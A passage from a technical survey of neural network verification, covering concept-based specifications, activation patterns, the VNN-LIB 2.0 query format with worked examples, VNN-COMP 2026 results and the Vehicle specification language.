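The bounds in the first constraint form a box around the embeddings of real images, but this box also contains vectors that no image produces. In the running example, the embedding consists of the two hidden values h1 = x1 + x2, which measures the concept "light", and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), which measures "contrast". The head computes h1 − h2 and outputs "low" if the result is below 1. The property "if predict(low), then contrast is not stronger than light" is true for every picture, because x1 − x2 never exceeds x1 + x2. But the smallest box around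 the embeddings, with h1 from 0 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1, contains the vector (0, 1), where the solver finds that contrast exceeds light by 1. No picture has this embedding, so the counterexample is spurious. MetaRoom's pixel boxes can also lead to spurious counterexamples.

### Results for trucks and cars

The experiments use RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, labelled by hand for 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and hair. The classifier is a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, and correctly classifies 96.73 per cent of the test images. CLIP reaches 98.79 per cent when it chooses the class whose captions best match the image. Both produce embeddings of 512 numbers, and the classifier's head is a single linear layer.

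Mangal and colleagues derived their properties from the attribute labels. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training images had it. For trucks, the relevant attributes are wheels, metallic, rectangular, tall, long and text. Pairing each of these six with each of the other twelve gives 72 comparisons, such as wheels > wings, and the ten classes together give 522. They attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on over 95 per cent of the training images.

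The paper tests the properties in three kinds of region. For trucks, these are a box around the embeddings of all images that the classifier labels as trucks, a box around those of the correctly labelled ones, and 11 smaller boxes around groups of images that activate similar neurons. For cars, there are 10 smaller boxes. The solver needed at most a few seconds per property. The paper reports the size of the violations rather than the number of proofs. Among the truck properties, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding in the large boxes, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large violation. A few of the small boxes showed no violation of any property, but each contained only one embedding. The paper concludes that the properties hold only in small regions, much as in local robustness.

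Violations were always smaller in the box around correctly labelled images. Mangal and colleagues expected this, because a classifier should be more likely to rely on the right concepts when its answer is right. However, this box lies inside the larger one, so its maximum violation could not have been higher, whatever concepts the classifier uses.

They also checked CLIP itself as a classifier and found a counterexample to every property. The box for a class extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the mean in each coordinate, and the violations rose from about 0.3 in the smallest box to about 6 in the largest. The counterexamples may come from a fault in CLIP or from boxes that are too permissive. An image generator produced pictures with recognisable car features from the mean embedding of the class "car", which supports the boxes. But a box in 512 dimensions can admit many unrealistic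 vectors and still leave out most real ones. If each coordinate independently followed a bell curve, even the largest box would contain only about one image in 20 billion. Real coordinates are not independent, so the true share is probably higher, but the paper does not measure it.

Searching for violations can be useful even when proofs are infeasible. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes falsifying concept-based properties to make networks more robust. A 2026 paper with the same main title applies such attacks to shortcuts, which are features that happen to occur with a label in the training data, such as the road under a truck.

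### A detector near the output

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had earlier attached a trained detector to one of the last layers of a network that Audi had developed as a backup for a conventional driving system. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should steer towards and the orientation it should have there. One property they specified for it is that it never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

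1. People label training images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. The values of a layer near the output become the inputs of a small detector network, which learns to reproduce these labels.
3. A verifier searches for values of that layer for which the detector returns "yes" and the remaining layers suggest the far left.

As with Con_spec, the verifier does not have to analyse the earlier layers, which may process millions of pixels. If it allows arbitrary values in step 3, a proof covers every image, but the values may be so unrealistic that no proof succeeds. Cheng and colleagues therefore record the range of values that the training images produce and search only within that range. While the car is driving, a monitor must warn whenever a value leaves the range, because the proof does not cover that image.

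A separate range for each neuron was often too loose. Also recording the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons improved it. This also works in the running example, where h1 − h2 always lies between 0 and 2. This condition excludes the impossible embedding (0, 1), whose difference is −1.

Using images from a section of the German A9 motorway, they proved the property about the far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead when the road bends to the right, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. The proof does not cover right-hand bends that the detector misses or images that trigger the monitor.

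### Networks inside a logical formula

Xie and colleagues use complete, separately trained networks as predicates. They call them specification networks. Their language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NeSAL), states a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the results. If f controls the car and g detects stop signs, the requirement from the beginning of this section becomes

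{x1 = x2}  y1 ← f(x1), y2 ← g(x2)  {if y2 = yes, then y1 = decelerate}.

The first condition gives both networks the same image, so a verifier can combine their constraints and search for a counterexample as usual. Xie and colleagues built a prototype of NeSAL on top of Marabou, although Cordeiro and colleagues list it among languages without an implementation.

A specification network can also describe which images are realistic. Xie and colleagues train an autoencoder and require the property to hold only for images that it reconstructs closely, because a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike the training data. When they removed this condition from a property about handwritten digits, none of the counterexamples they found resembled a digit, and many looked like random noise. With the condition, they show counterexamples that look like digits.

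The tests covered 2,200 verification tasks, each limited to 30 minutes. All networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic sign images had only 16 by 16 pixels.

| Property | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector for class c returns "yes", the classifier answers c | counterexamples, one timeout | proved for all networks |
| If the autoencoder redraws the image well, the classifier is confident in its answer | counterexamples | counterexamples |
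| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | counterexamples | counterexamples |

The proofs cover 50 of the 2,200 tasks, with five pairs of networks for each of ten kinds of traffic sign. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and they suspect that the signs' low resolution made the proofs possible. A proof of this property means that the two networks never disagree in one particular way on any input. The proof would also succeed if the detector never returned "yes". The paper does not report the specification networks' accuracy, so this may have happened, but running each detector on a few test images would show whether it did.

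### Patterns of active neurons

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) relies on the tendency of images of the same class to activate the same neurons, rather than on a trained detector. A neural activation pattern consists of a set A of neurons that must be active and a set D of neurons that must be inactive. In the running example, the pattern in which the ReLU of x1 − x2 is inactive describes all pictures with x1 ≤ x2. These pictures form a triangle that covers half the square, and some of them are far apart.

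The pattern for a digit comes from running the network on all training images of that digit. A neuron enters A if it is active on at least a fraction δ of the images, and D if it is inactive on at least that fraction. With δ = 1, only neurons that behave the same way on every training image enter the pattern. Lowering δ adds neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern. The table adds up the reported figures for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

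| δ | Images that follow the pattern of their own digit | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1, however far it is from any training image. The proof is feasible partly because each neuron in the pattern has a known state, which leaves fewer ReLUs to split. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent. This figure applies only to the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it for MNIST as a whole. Boxes around training images cover far fewer test images. The largest radius in the 2021 competition was 0.05, and even the closest two images of the same digit differ by far more than that in some pixel. Geng and colleagues also proved that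 no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

A specification can also combine patterns with local robustness. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples to robustness and required the changed image to follow the pattern. At δ = 0.99, they proved all seven robust for pixel changes of 0.05, and six for changes of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they proved three of seven images robust at ten times the original radius, but only with δ = 0.9. The network still misclassifies the original counterexamples, but the new property excludes them because they do not follow the pattern. A user would therefore have to check whether each new image follows the pattern and treat the network's answer as unverified if it does not.

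Patterns with fewer neurons admit more images, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest ones that suffice. *Prophecy* (2025) also infers formal properties from neuron activations. These patterns may not correspond to human concepts. The pattern for the digit 1 is named after the label of the images it comes from, but its neurons need not represent anything like "a vertical stroke". If all training images of trucks show a road, the pattern for trucks may depend on the road.

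### How accurate are the concepts?

The four designs do not close the embedding gap, because each proof relies on an unproved link between a number and a human concept. Published measurements of this link differ widely.

| Design | What links the proof to the concept | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Con_spec | concept directions from CLIP; map from the classifier to CLIP | the map explains 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings; comparisons mostly hold on images of the right class |
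| Detector near the output | the detector; bounds that a monitor checks | no error rate; close to chance for traffic in neighbouring lanes |
| NeSAL | specification networks | not reported |
| Activation patterns | labels of the training images | at δ = 0.99, 78% of test images follow the right pattern |

The map to CLIP is imperfect. In one example, CLIP correctly identifies a plane that the ResNet calls a ship, but applying CLIP's method to the mapped ResNet embedding also gives "ship". Mangal and colleagues reply that the map does not have to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, as long as the resulting concept strengths agree with human judgement. Arguably, the map should also carry over the ResNet's mistakes, since the property is about the ResNet. A stricter guarantee could add a margin to allow for the map's error. The two concept directions have length 1, so an error of length e in the mapped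 embedding changes the difference between two strengths, before division by the embedding's length, by at most 2e. But this requires a bound on the error for every image, and the published figures are averages.

To test the concept strengths directly, Mangal and colleagues calculated how often the expected comparisons hold on test images of each class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons that involve text, both for CLIP alone and with the map. A weakness of this test is that a function could pass it by recognising trucks and reporting every attribute they usually have, without detecting attributes such as wheels in the image.

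*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests for this problem by comparing images of the same class with and without a concept. CLIP gave the higher score to the image without the concept 40 to 50 per cent of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. RIVAL-10 has attribute labels for each image, so the same test could be run there, for example by comparing trucks with and without visible wheels.

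Mangal and colleagues respond by verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well, and they expect larger models to represent more concepts well. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) points out that an earlier study, which concluded that models like CLIP learn simple concepts badly, used finely divided categories such as bird species. CLIP is known to be weak on these categories, and its best version identifies only 49.5 per cent of the birds in one such data set, so wheels and wings may be easier. Names for single neurons also need testing. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a ResNet-18 neuron with two proposed labels, both based on images that activate it strongly. New images of a curly dense coat activated the neuron 98 per cent of the time, but new images of small round beards did so only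 26 per cent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues account for detector errors statistically. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the detector misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on the training images that the detector misses. When the feature is rare, this probability can be high even if the detector misses many of the images that show it. If 2 per cent of all images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses half of them, γ is 1 per cent and the guarantee holds with probability 99 per cent, but it doesn't cover half of the images with bends.

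Which errors are harmful depends on where the concept appears in the formula. In "if the road bends right, do not steer left", missed bends weaken the guarantee, while false alarms only make the proof harder. In "if predict(truck), then wheels > ears", a function that overestimates wheels is harmful because it makes the property easier to satisfy.

Some concepts can no longer be detected near the network's output. Cheng and colleagues could not train a useful detector for traffic in neighbouring lanes, and suggest that the network discards information that is irrelevant to steering. An earlier layer might retain this information, but using that layer would require the verifier to analyse more of the network.

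Xie and colleagues recommend training specification networks on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply these networks. Independence matters because the property can hold when both networks make the same mistake. A detector that reads the tested network's own layers cannot be fully independent. Suppose the encoder gives a partly hidden stop sign the same embedding as an empty road. The detector then misses the sign and the car drives on, but the property still holds. A separate specification network might detect the sign, in which case the verifier would report a counterexample.

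## What can the standard query format express?

A verifier cannot check a sentence such as "the car slows down if the image shows a stop sign" until somebody turns it into a query. Most verifiers take queries in VNN-LIB, the standard format. The network is in a separate file, normally in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which stores it as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs, together with their weights. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB suits local robustness but has no direct way to compare two runs. Version 2.0, which *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced in December 2025, adds one. Requirements about time, data sets or concepts still need a translation, and some have no practical one.

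### A query in version 1.0

Suppose the running example has to stay below 0.9 when x1 is between 0 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.5. In version 1.0, the query is

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 0.5)))
(assert (<= 0.9 Y0))
```

Each operator comes before its arguments, so (<= 0.0 X0) means 0 ≤ X0. Names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs, counted from zero, and names beginning with Y stand for its outputs. The query describes a counterexample, such as the input (1, 0.5), which satisfies all three assertions.

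Under this naming rule, a query cannot refer to a second network or a second run. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) criticises three further omissions.

- Version 1.0 has no types, so the query does not determine whether 0.9 is a real number or a 32-bit floating-point number.
- It has no formal grammar, and developers wrote parsers that accept different variants.
- It has no formal meaning, so nobody can prove that a verifier, or a program that writes queries, treats them correctly.

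The missing grammar makes it hard even to tell what version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues state that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, but Ladner and colleagues say that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints.

Version 1.0 also lacks abstraction, so a user cannot define something once and refer to it by name. Each robustness query for a 784-pixel image must therefore list all 1,568 bounds. Version 2.0 does not add abstraction and leaves such definitions to higher-level languages that compile to VNN-LIB.

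### Merging networks into one file

Before version 2.0, researchers compared two runs of a network by self-composition, merging the copies into one ONNX file. In the running example, this file has inputs X0 to X3 and outputs Y0 and Y1. The NN4Sys benchmark also has monotonicity queries that compare two inputs. These queries exist in the 1.0 format too, so a single network file has to process both inputs.

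Roy and colleagues object to merging for two reasons. First, the verifier receives one large network with no indication that its halves are identical, so it cannot carry bounds over from one copy to the other. Second, the verifier checks a different file from the one that runs in the product, so a mistake in the merging script could produce a valid proof about a network that nobody uses.

Some of the benchmarks' other workarounds are no longer necessary either. LinearizeNN's extra connection is one, and the auxiliary network g for the property f ≤ 2·x2 is another. With an input named X and an output named Y, version 2.0 can describe a violation of this property in one line:

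```
(assert (> Y[0] (* 2.0 X[1])))
```

The format still has no sines or cosines, so ml4acopf would continue to need a component that calculates them. But the query could now declare this component as a separate network from the one that predicts power flows.

### What a network declaration contains

A 2.0 query consists of a version number, one or more network declarations, and the assertions, in that order. Each declaration names a network and gives each input and output a name, an element type such as float32, and a shape. The shape [2] means a list of two numbers, and [1,28,28] means one 28-by-28 grid.

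Whoever starts the verifier assigns an ONNX file to each declared network, since the declaration does not name one. The verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order. Their names in the query can differ from those in the file, so users don't have to rewrite their queries when they re-export a network with new input or output names. But matching by order is a weaker safeguard than matching by name. If a new export swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, the query remains valid but specifies a different property.

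A network can have several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes an image and ten metadata values and returns a bounding box and 1,000 class scores. A query can also name values inside the network with `declare-hidden`. This declaration must use the name from the ONNX file, so exporting the network again can break it.

Two optional statements relate one declaration to an earlier one.

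- `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file. Two files that compute the same function do not qualify.
- `isomorphic-to` means that the two networks have the same graph but may have different weights, as after retraining.

In the running example, the replacement network 2·ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) has the same layers as f but different weights, so a query can declare it isomorphic to f. The other replacement, h(x1, x2) = 2·x2, has no ReLUs, so it must be declared without either statement. In both cases, the query for ε-equivalence sets the inputs of the two networks equal and requires their outputs to differ by more than ε. Both statements help a solver by letting it reuse bounds from one network for the other.

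Both sides of a comparison must have the same element type, and the format does not convert one type into another, even where the conversion would lose nothing. This limits `isomorphic-to`, which allows the two networks to have different element types. A user can declare a network with 16-bit inputs isomorphic to one with 32-bit inputs, but no assertion can set their inputs equal. The comparison is only possible in a query over real numbers, which ignores the element types in the files.

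### Global robustness, written out

The following query checks whether the running example is globally robust on the unit square, meaning that inputs that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate must give outputs that differ by at most 0.3. The line numbers are not part of the query.

```
 1  (vnnlib-version 2.0)
 2  (declare-network f
 3    (declare-input a real [2])
 4    (declare-output fa real [1]))
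 5  (declare-network f_copy
 6    (equal-to f)
 7    (declare-input b real [2])
 8    (declare-output fb real [1]))
 9  (assert (and (>= a[0] 0.0) (<= a[0] 1.0)))
10  (assert (and (>= a[1] 0.0) (<= a[1] 1.0)))
11  (assert (and (>= b[0] 0.0) (<= b[0] 1.0)))
12  (assert (and (>= b[1] 0.0) (<= b[1] 1.0)))
13  (assert (and (<= (- a[0] b[0]) 0.1) (<= (- b[0] a[0]) 0.1)))
14  (assert (and (<= (- a[1] b[1]) 0.1) (<= (- b[1] a[1]) 0.1)))
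15  (assert (or (> (- fa[0] fb[0]) 0.3) (> (- fb[0] fa[0]) 0.3)))
```

- Line 1 gives the version of the format.
- Lines 2 to 4 declare the first run. Its input a is a pair of real numbers, with a[0] for x1 and a[1] for x2, and its output is fa.
- Lines 5 to 8 declare the second run, with input b and output fb. Line 6 tells the verifier that it uses the same network. The name has an underscore because the published grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores, although one of the paper's own examples is called `f-copy`.
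- Lines 9 to 12 keep both inputs in the unit square.
- Lines 13 and 14 keep the inputs close. The grammar has no absolute value, so |a[0] − b[0]| ≤ 0.1 becomes two inequalities joined by "and".
- Line 15 requires the outputs to be more than 0.3 apart. This also takes two inequalities, but joined by "or", because either output may be the larger one.

The formal meaning of the query is a single question:

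does there exist a pair (a, b) that satisfies every assertion?

If the answer is "unsatisfiable", every pair that satisfies lines 9 to 14 violates line 15, so its outputs are at most 0.3 apart, as the property requires. This is the correct answer for the running example, where the true maximum difference is 0.2. If the limit in line 15 were 0.15, a verifier could return the counterexample a = (0.1, 0.1) and b = (0, 0). A 2.0 counterexample contains only inputs, but anyone can run the network on them to find the outputs, here 0.2 and 0.

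Because the query describes a violation, mistakes can easily produce misleading answers. Writing the desired condition, "at most 0.3", in line 15 makes the query satisfiable, but a solution such as a = b = (0, 0) is not a violation. Swapping 0.0 and 1.0 in line 9 makes the query unsatisfiable for any network, because no input satisfies that line. One precaution is to run the query without line 15 first and check that it is satisfiable, as it should be.

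The query also grows with the input. For two images of 784 pixels, the equivalents of lines 9 to 14 contain 4,704 inequalities.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers from the standard, so they allow a verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers if all the types declared in the query are `real`. Whoever writes such a query accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it runs. If the query uses a type such as float32 or float64, an "unsatisfiable" result must hold for the rounded calculation.

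The difference can change the answer. If the limit in line 15 is set to 0.2, the query remains unsatisfiable over the real numbers, because the outputs are never more than 0.2 apart. We can then replace `real` with `float64` and take the inputs a = (0.1, 0.2) and b = (0, 0.1).

1. The closeness conditions hold, because both differences come out as exactly the 64-bit number for 0.1.
2. For a, the network adds 0.1 and 0.2. The rounded sum is 0.30000000000000004, and the second ReLU returns 0.
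3. For b, the output is 0.1.
4. The difference between the outputs is 0.20000000000000004, which is greater than the 64-bit number for 0.2.

The pair is a counterexample, so the property is true of the function but false of the program. With the original limit of 0.3, rounding errors of this size cannot matter.

### A definition that does not depend on ONNX

A formal meaning for VNN-LIB seems to require one for ONNX, since a VNN-LIB query constrains the outputs of an ONNX network. ONNX has no formal meaning. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of one, but according to Roy and colleagues, the group had not announced a release date by 2026. ONNX also changes between versions.

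Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to what they call a network theory. This is a list of everything that a model format has to supply:

- the element types, and the set of numbers that each one stands for;
- a way to refer to a network's outputs and intermediate values;
- a rule for when two networks are isomorphic;
- the function that each network computes;
- the meaning of comparisons, addition and multiplication.

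The rest of the definition works for any theory that supplies the items in this list. If a future version of ONNX adds a new floating-point type, only the theory changes. Real-valued queries use a theory whose only type is `real`. A theory could also describe a different model format, such as PyTorch's.

The verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file, not from the query. If two files in one query use different versions of ONNX's set of operations, the verifier must currently stop with an error. This can be a nuisance when comparing a new network with one from several years ago.

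The complete definition also exists in Agda, a theorem prover that mechanically checks definitions and proofs. The check ensures that the grammar, type rules and meaning of queries fit together. Developers can build on the Agda definition to prove, for example, that simplifying a query preserves its meaning. The definition does not establish that any existing verifier is correct, and it does not replace the missing definition of ONNX. The exact meaning of a float32 query therefore still depends on somebody supplying a description of the rounded calculation.

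### What the format leaves out

VNN-LIB 2.0 has no temporal operators, data sets or named concepts. A tool can often translate them into what the format does have.

**Time.** A requirement with a fixed number of steps becomes one declaration per step. For the toy loop, in which f(x, x) = 2x and the next state is x − f(x, x)/4, three copies of f cover steps 0 to 3. If the first copy has input a and output fa, and the second has input b, this line connects them:

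```
(assert (== b[0] (- a[0] (* 0.25 fa[0]))))
```

Further equations require both inputs of each copy to contain the same state. A counterexample to "eventually x ≤ 0.2" has x > 0.2 at every step, so the query joins four inequalities with "and". A counterexample to "always x ≤ 1.2" needs x > 1.2 at only one step, so the query joins the inequalities with "or". This encoding doesn't require a network that calculates a signal temporal logic score. But the query needs a hundred declarations for a hundred steps, and the plant must be a network or consist of additions, subtractions and multiplications.

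Without a time limit, this translation never ends, so someone must instead find a certificate, such as an invariant or a Lyapunov function. The format can express the one-step conditions a certificate must satisfy, but not the search for one.

A property of a whole data set, such as "robust at every test image", can be written as one query per image or as a single query with an "or" over the boxes around all the images. The single query shows only whether some image fails. Checking "robust at 95 per cent of the test images" requires a program outside the format to count the answers to the per-image queries.

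**Concepts.** A concept that has its own network, such as a stop sign detector, becomes a second declaration. The query sets the two images equal pixel by pixel, requires the detector to return "yes", and requires the controller not to slow down. The comparisons of concept directions in Con_spec become linear inequalities on a declared hidden layer. Even a fixed threshold for the cosine is possible, although the grammar has neither division nor square roots. For a direction q of length 1 and a threshold t of at least 0, the condition cos(z, q) > t is equivalent to

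z·q > 0 and (z·q)² > t²·(z·z),

which uses only multiplication and addition. This is a nonlinear constraint, so fewer verifiers can handle it. The translation also loses the link to the concept, because to the verifier "stop_sign" is just a variable name.

A query cannot express properties with **alternating quantifiers**, such as the lender's promise that for every x1 there is an x2 with f(x1, x2) ≥ 1.2. A query tests whether suitable inputs exist, and its assertions cannot contain a "for all" or another "there exists".

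If x2 can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, three copies of f with the same x1 are enough. The query requires all three outputs to be below 1.2, and x1 = 0.1 satisfies it with outputs of 0, 0.6 and 1.1. For a continuous x2, one can replace "there exists" with a fixed x2. Setting x2 = 1 gives the query "is there an x1 with f(x1, 1) < 1.2?" If this were unsatisfiable, the promise would hold. A counterexample refutes the promise only if no other x2 would have given a higher output. With x2 = 0.5, the query returns cases such as x1 = 0.5, where the output is 1, although x2 = 1 would have given 1.5.

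Wurm's result on backdoors suggests that no general translation of manageable size exists.

### Uptake at VNN-COMP 2026

Daggitt expected verifier developers to find the change easy. The release included ready-made parsers, which were between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those of some existing verifiers. It also defined named subsets of the language and standard commands for a verifier to report its capabilities, so a verifier can adopt the new format without supporting queries that involve several networks.

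All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both the 1.0 and 2.0 formats, as did two of the six in the extended track. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 versions and fell back to 1.0 for constructs they did not support, but do not list which tools fell back. According to its developer's description, SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling, accepts 1.0 queries. PyRAT's developers, by contrast, extended their tool to handle several networks and inputs, using bounds that track the relations between them. Agate still merges the network and the query into a single model, but does this inside the verifier rather than in a script written by the user.

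Tools had no fallback for the four benchmarks that existed only in version 2.0. Each contains 50 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The table shows how many queries each tool proved and refuted. A dash means Ladner and colleagues list no result, which can also happen when a tool timed out on every query.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | n2v | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
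| Adaptive cruise control | 34 / 16 | 32 / 17 | 32 / 17 | 23 / 16 | 18 / 1 | – |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 / 4 | 34 / 4 | 40 / 0 | – | – | 28 / 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | – | 0 / 50 | 0 / 47 |
| Smart turn | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | – | – | – | – |

Every query in the monotonicity and smart turn benchmarks was false, so these benchmarks tested the search for counterexamples and provide no evidence about proofs. The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark is more informative. Its name suggests that it compares pairs of networks with the same structure, and α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 queries.

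For the next competition, the organisers plan to use only version 2.0, along with its standard commands.

### Counterexamples near a boundary

Even when a format has a precise meaning, it can be unclear whether a particular counterexample is real, because checking it requires running the network, which introduces rounding errors. The 2026 rules therefore allow a tolerance of 0.0001 for the outputs but none for the input. The organisers ignore the outputs a tool reports and calculate them with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks.

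Consider again the robustness query with a limit of 0.2, which no pair satisfies over the real numbers.

- The inputs (0.10003, 0.10003) and (0, 0) give outputs 0.20006 apart. The outputs violate the limit, but the inputs are too far apart, so the rules reject the pair. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on every constraint, as in the approach of earlier years, it would have counted.
- The inputs (0.09999, 0.09999) and (0, 0) are close enough, but their outputs are only 0.19998 apart. The violation needs the tolerance. A tool that returns this pair gets full points, and so does a tool that reports a proof.

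Something like the second case probably happened in the adaptive cruise control benchmark. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, proving 34 and refuting 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. At least one query must therefore have received both a proof and an accepted counterexample, yet none of the three tools lost points.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes results reproducible but does not give borderline cases a definite answer. Using another program or adding the numbers in a different order could put the same output on the other side of the limit.

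## What do higher-level specification languages add?

Specifying global robustness by hand in VNN-LIB 2.0 takes 15 lines for the running example and several thousand inequalities for two 784-pixel images. Nearly all of this is repetition that a program could generate. In a higher-level specification language such as Vehicle, CAISAR or DNNP, the user writes the property once, in a form close to ordinary mathematics, and a compiler translates it into queries. These languages are more general than Con_spec, which only covers statements about concepts and predicted labels.

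### A property in Vehicle

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language in which a specification is a list of typed definitions. The specification below requires the running example to be globally robust on the unit square. The line numbers are not part of the specification.

```
 1  @network
 2  f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]
 3
 4  inSquare : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
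 5  inSquare x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1
 6
 7  small : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
 8  small d = forall i . -0.1 <= d ! i <= 0.1
 9
10  @property
11  robust : Bool
12  robust = forall a d .
13    inSquare a and inSquare (a + d) and small d =>
14    -0.3 <= f (a + d) ! 0 - f a ! 0 <= 0.3
```

A tensor is a list, grid or higher-dimensional array of numbers. `x ! i` is entry `i` of `x`, and `=>` means "implies". Lines 12 to 14 require that changing each input by at most 0.1 never changes the output by more than 0.3.

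This has several advantages over a handwritten query.

- Definitions have names. Anyone who wants to change the limit of 0.1 edits line 8 and nothing else.
- The specification describes the desired behaviour. The compiler turns it into a search for a counterexample, so the author cannot forget to negate a condition.
- Types include sizes, which makes them dependent types, or types that depend on values. The type checker rejects f a ! 1 before any verifier starts, because the output has only one entry, numbered 0. For a 784-pixel image, only the 2s in the types would change.
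- A declaration marked `@dataset` links the specification to a file of examples. The property can then have one truth value per example, which makes it easy to count how many pass. A declaration marked `@parameter` leaves a number open until somebody runs the compiler.

### How the compiler produces queries

A VNN-LIB query can only refer to the inputs, outputs and inner values of networks. The specification above also has a variable d, which is the difference between two inputs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, by Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, describes an algorithm that removes such variables. It works as follows on the example.

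1. The "forall" over a and d becomes a search for values of a and d that meet the conditions in line 13 and violate line 14. The violation is that the difference between the outputs is below −0.3 or above 0.3.
2. The "forall" over i covers only two positions, so it becomes two conditions joined by "and".
3. Each application of the network receives new variables for its input and output. If p is the input of the first and q that of the second, the compiler records the equations p = a and q = a + d.
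4. Solving these equations gives a = p and d = q − p. After substitution, the condition on d reads −0.1 ≤ q[i] − p[i] ≤ 0.1.

The result contains only network variables and is the same as the query from the previous section, except for the names. A larger specification can produce many queries, which the compiler arranges in a tree of "and" and "or" so that it can combine the verifier's answers.

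Step 4 could be slow, because standard methods for solving n linear equations take on the order of n³ operations, or about 480 million for a 784-pixel image. So the compiler first looks for an equation between whole tensors, such as p = a, which counts as one equation however large the image is. It splits a tensor into rows, and rows into single numbers, only if it finds no such equation.

On a laptop processor, the compiler translated all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity, compile time grew linearly as the number of inputs rose from 100 to 6,000. No method's compile time can grow more slowly, because the queries themselves grow linearly. When Daggitt and colleagues made the compiler solve for every number separately, compiling robustness became impractical even for fairly small networks. These times do not include verification.

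The compiler merges repeated applications of the network, because each unnecessary copy makes the verifier's task harder. For example, the condition "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" mentions the network twice but needs only one run. Comparing the text of applications would miss some duplicates, such as f(u) and f(v) when another condition requires u = v. The compiler therefore waits until it has removed the user's variables, groups the network inputs that must be equal, and keeps one application from each group. Users can also nest applications. With a function step(x) = x − f(x, x)/4, they can write three steps of the toy loop as step(step(step(x))), and the compiler supplies the equations that connect the copies.

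The compiler rejects specifications with alternating quantifiers, such as the lender's promise, because VNN-LIB cannot express them. It accepts specifications that contain both a "forall" and an "exists" if neither is inside the other, because each becomes a separate part of the tree.

It also rejects a specification if it cannot recover a user's variable from the network's inputs. For example, if the variable is a speed v and the network receives v², a solver for linear equations cannot undo the square. The algorithm can use other equation solvers, so a more powerful one would allow more transformations.

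### The embedding gap in metres

Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the embedding gap with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line. The controller network receives the current and previous readings and outputs y, a change in sideways velocity. Networks learn best from numbers in a small, fixed range, so the software first converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to a number between 0 and 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8.

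The safety requirement applies when both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre:

−1.25 < y + 2·(current reading) − (previous reading) < 1.25.

A verifier checks the network alone, which never receives metres. If x0 and x1 are the converted readings, the requirement changes as follows.

| | In metres | In the query |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed readings | −3.25 to 3.25 | 0.09375 to 0.90625 |
| First kind of violation | y + 2·current − previous ≥ 1.25 | y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25 |
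| Second kind of violation | y + 2·current − previous ≤ −1.25 | y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≤ 2.75 |

An engineer can check the middle column against the design of the car, but hardly anyone would notice a wrong number in the last one. In Vehicle, the user writes the requirement in metres and defines the conversion as a function:

```
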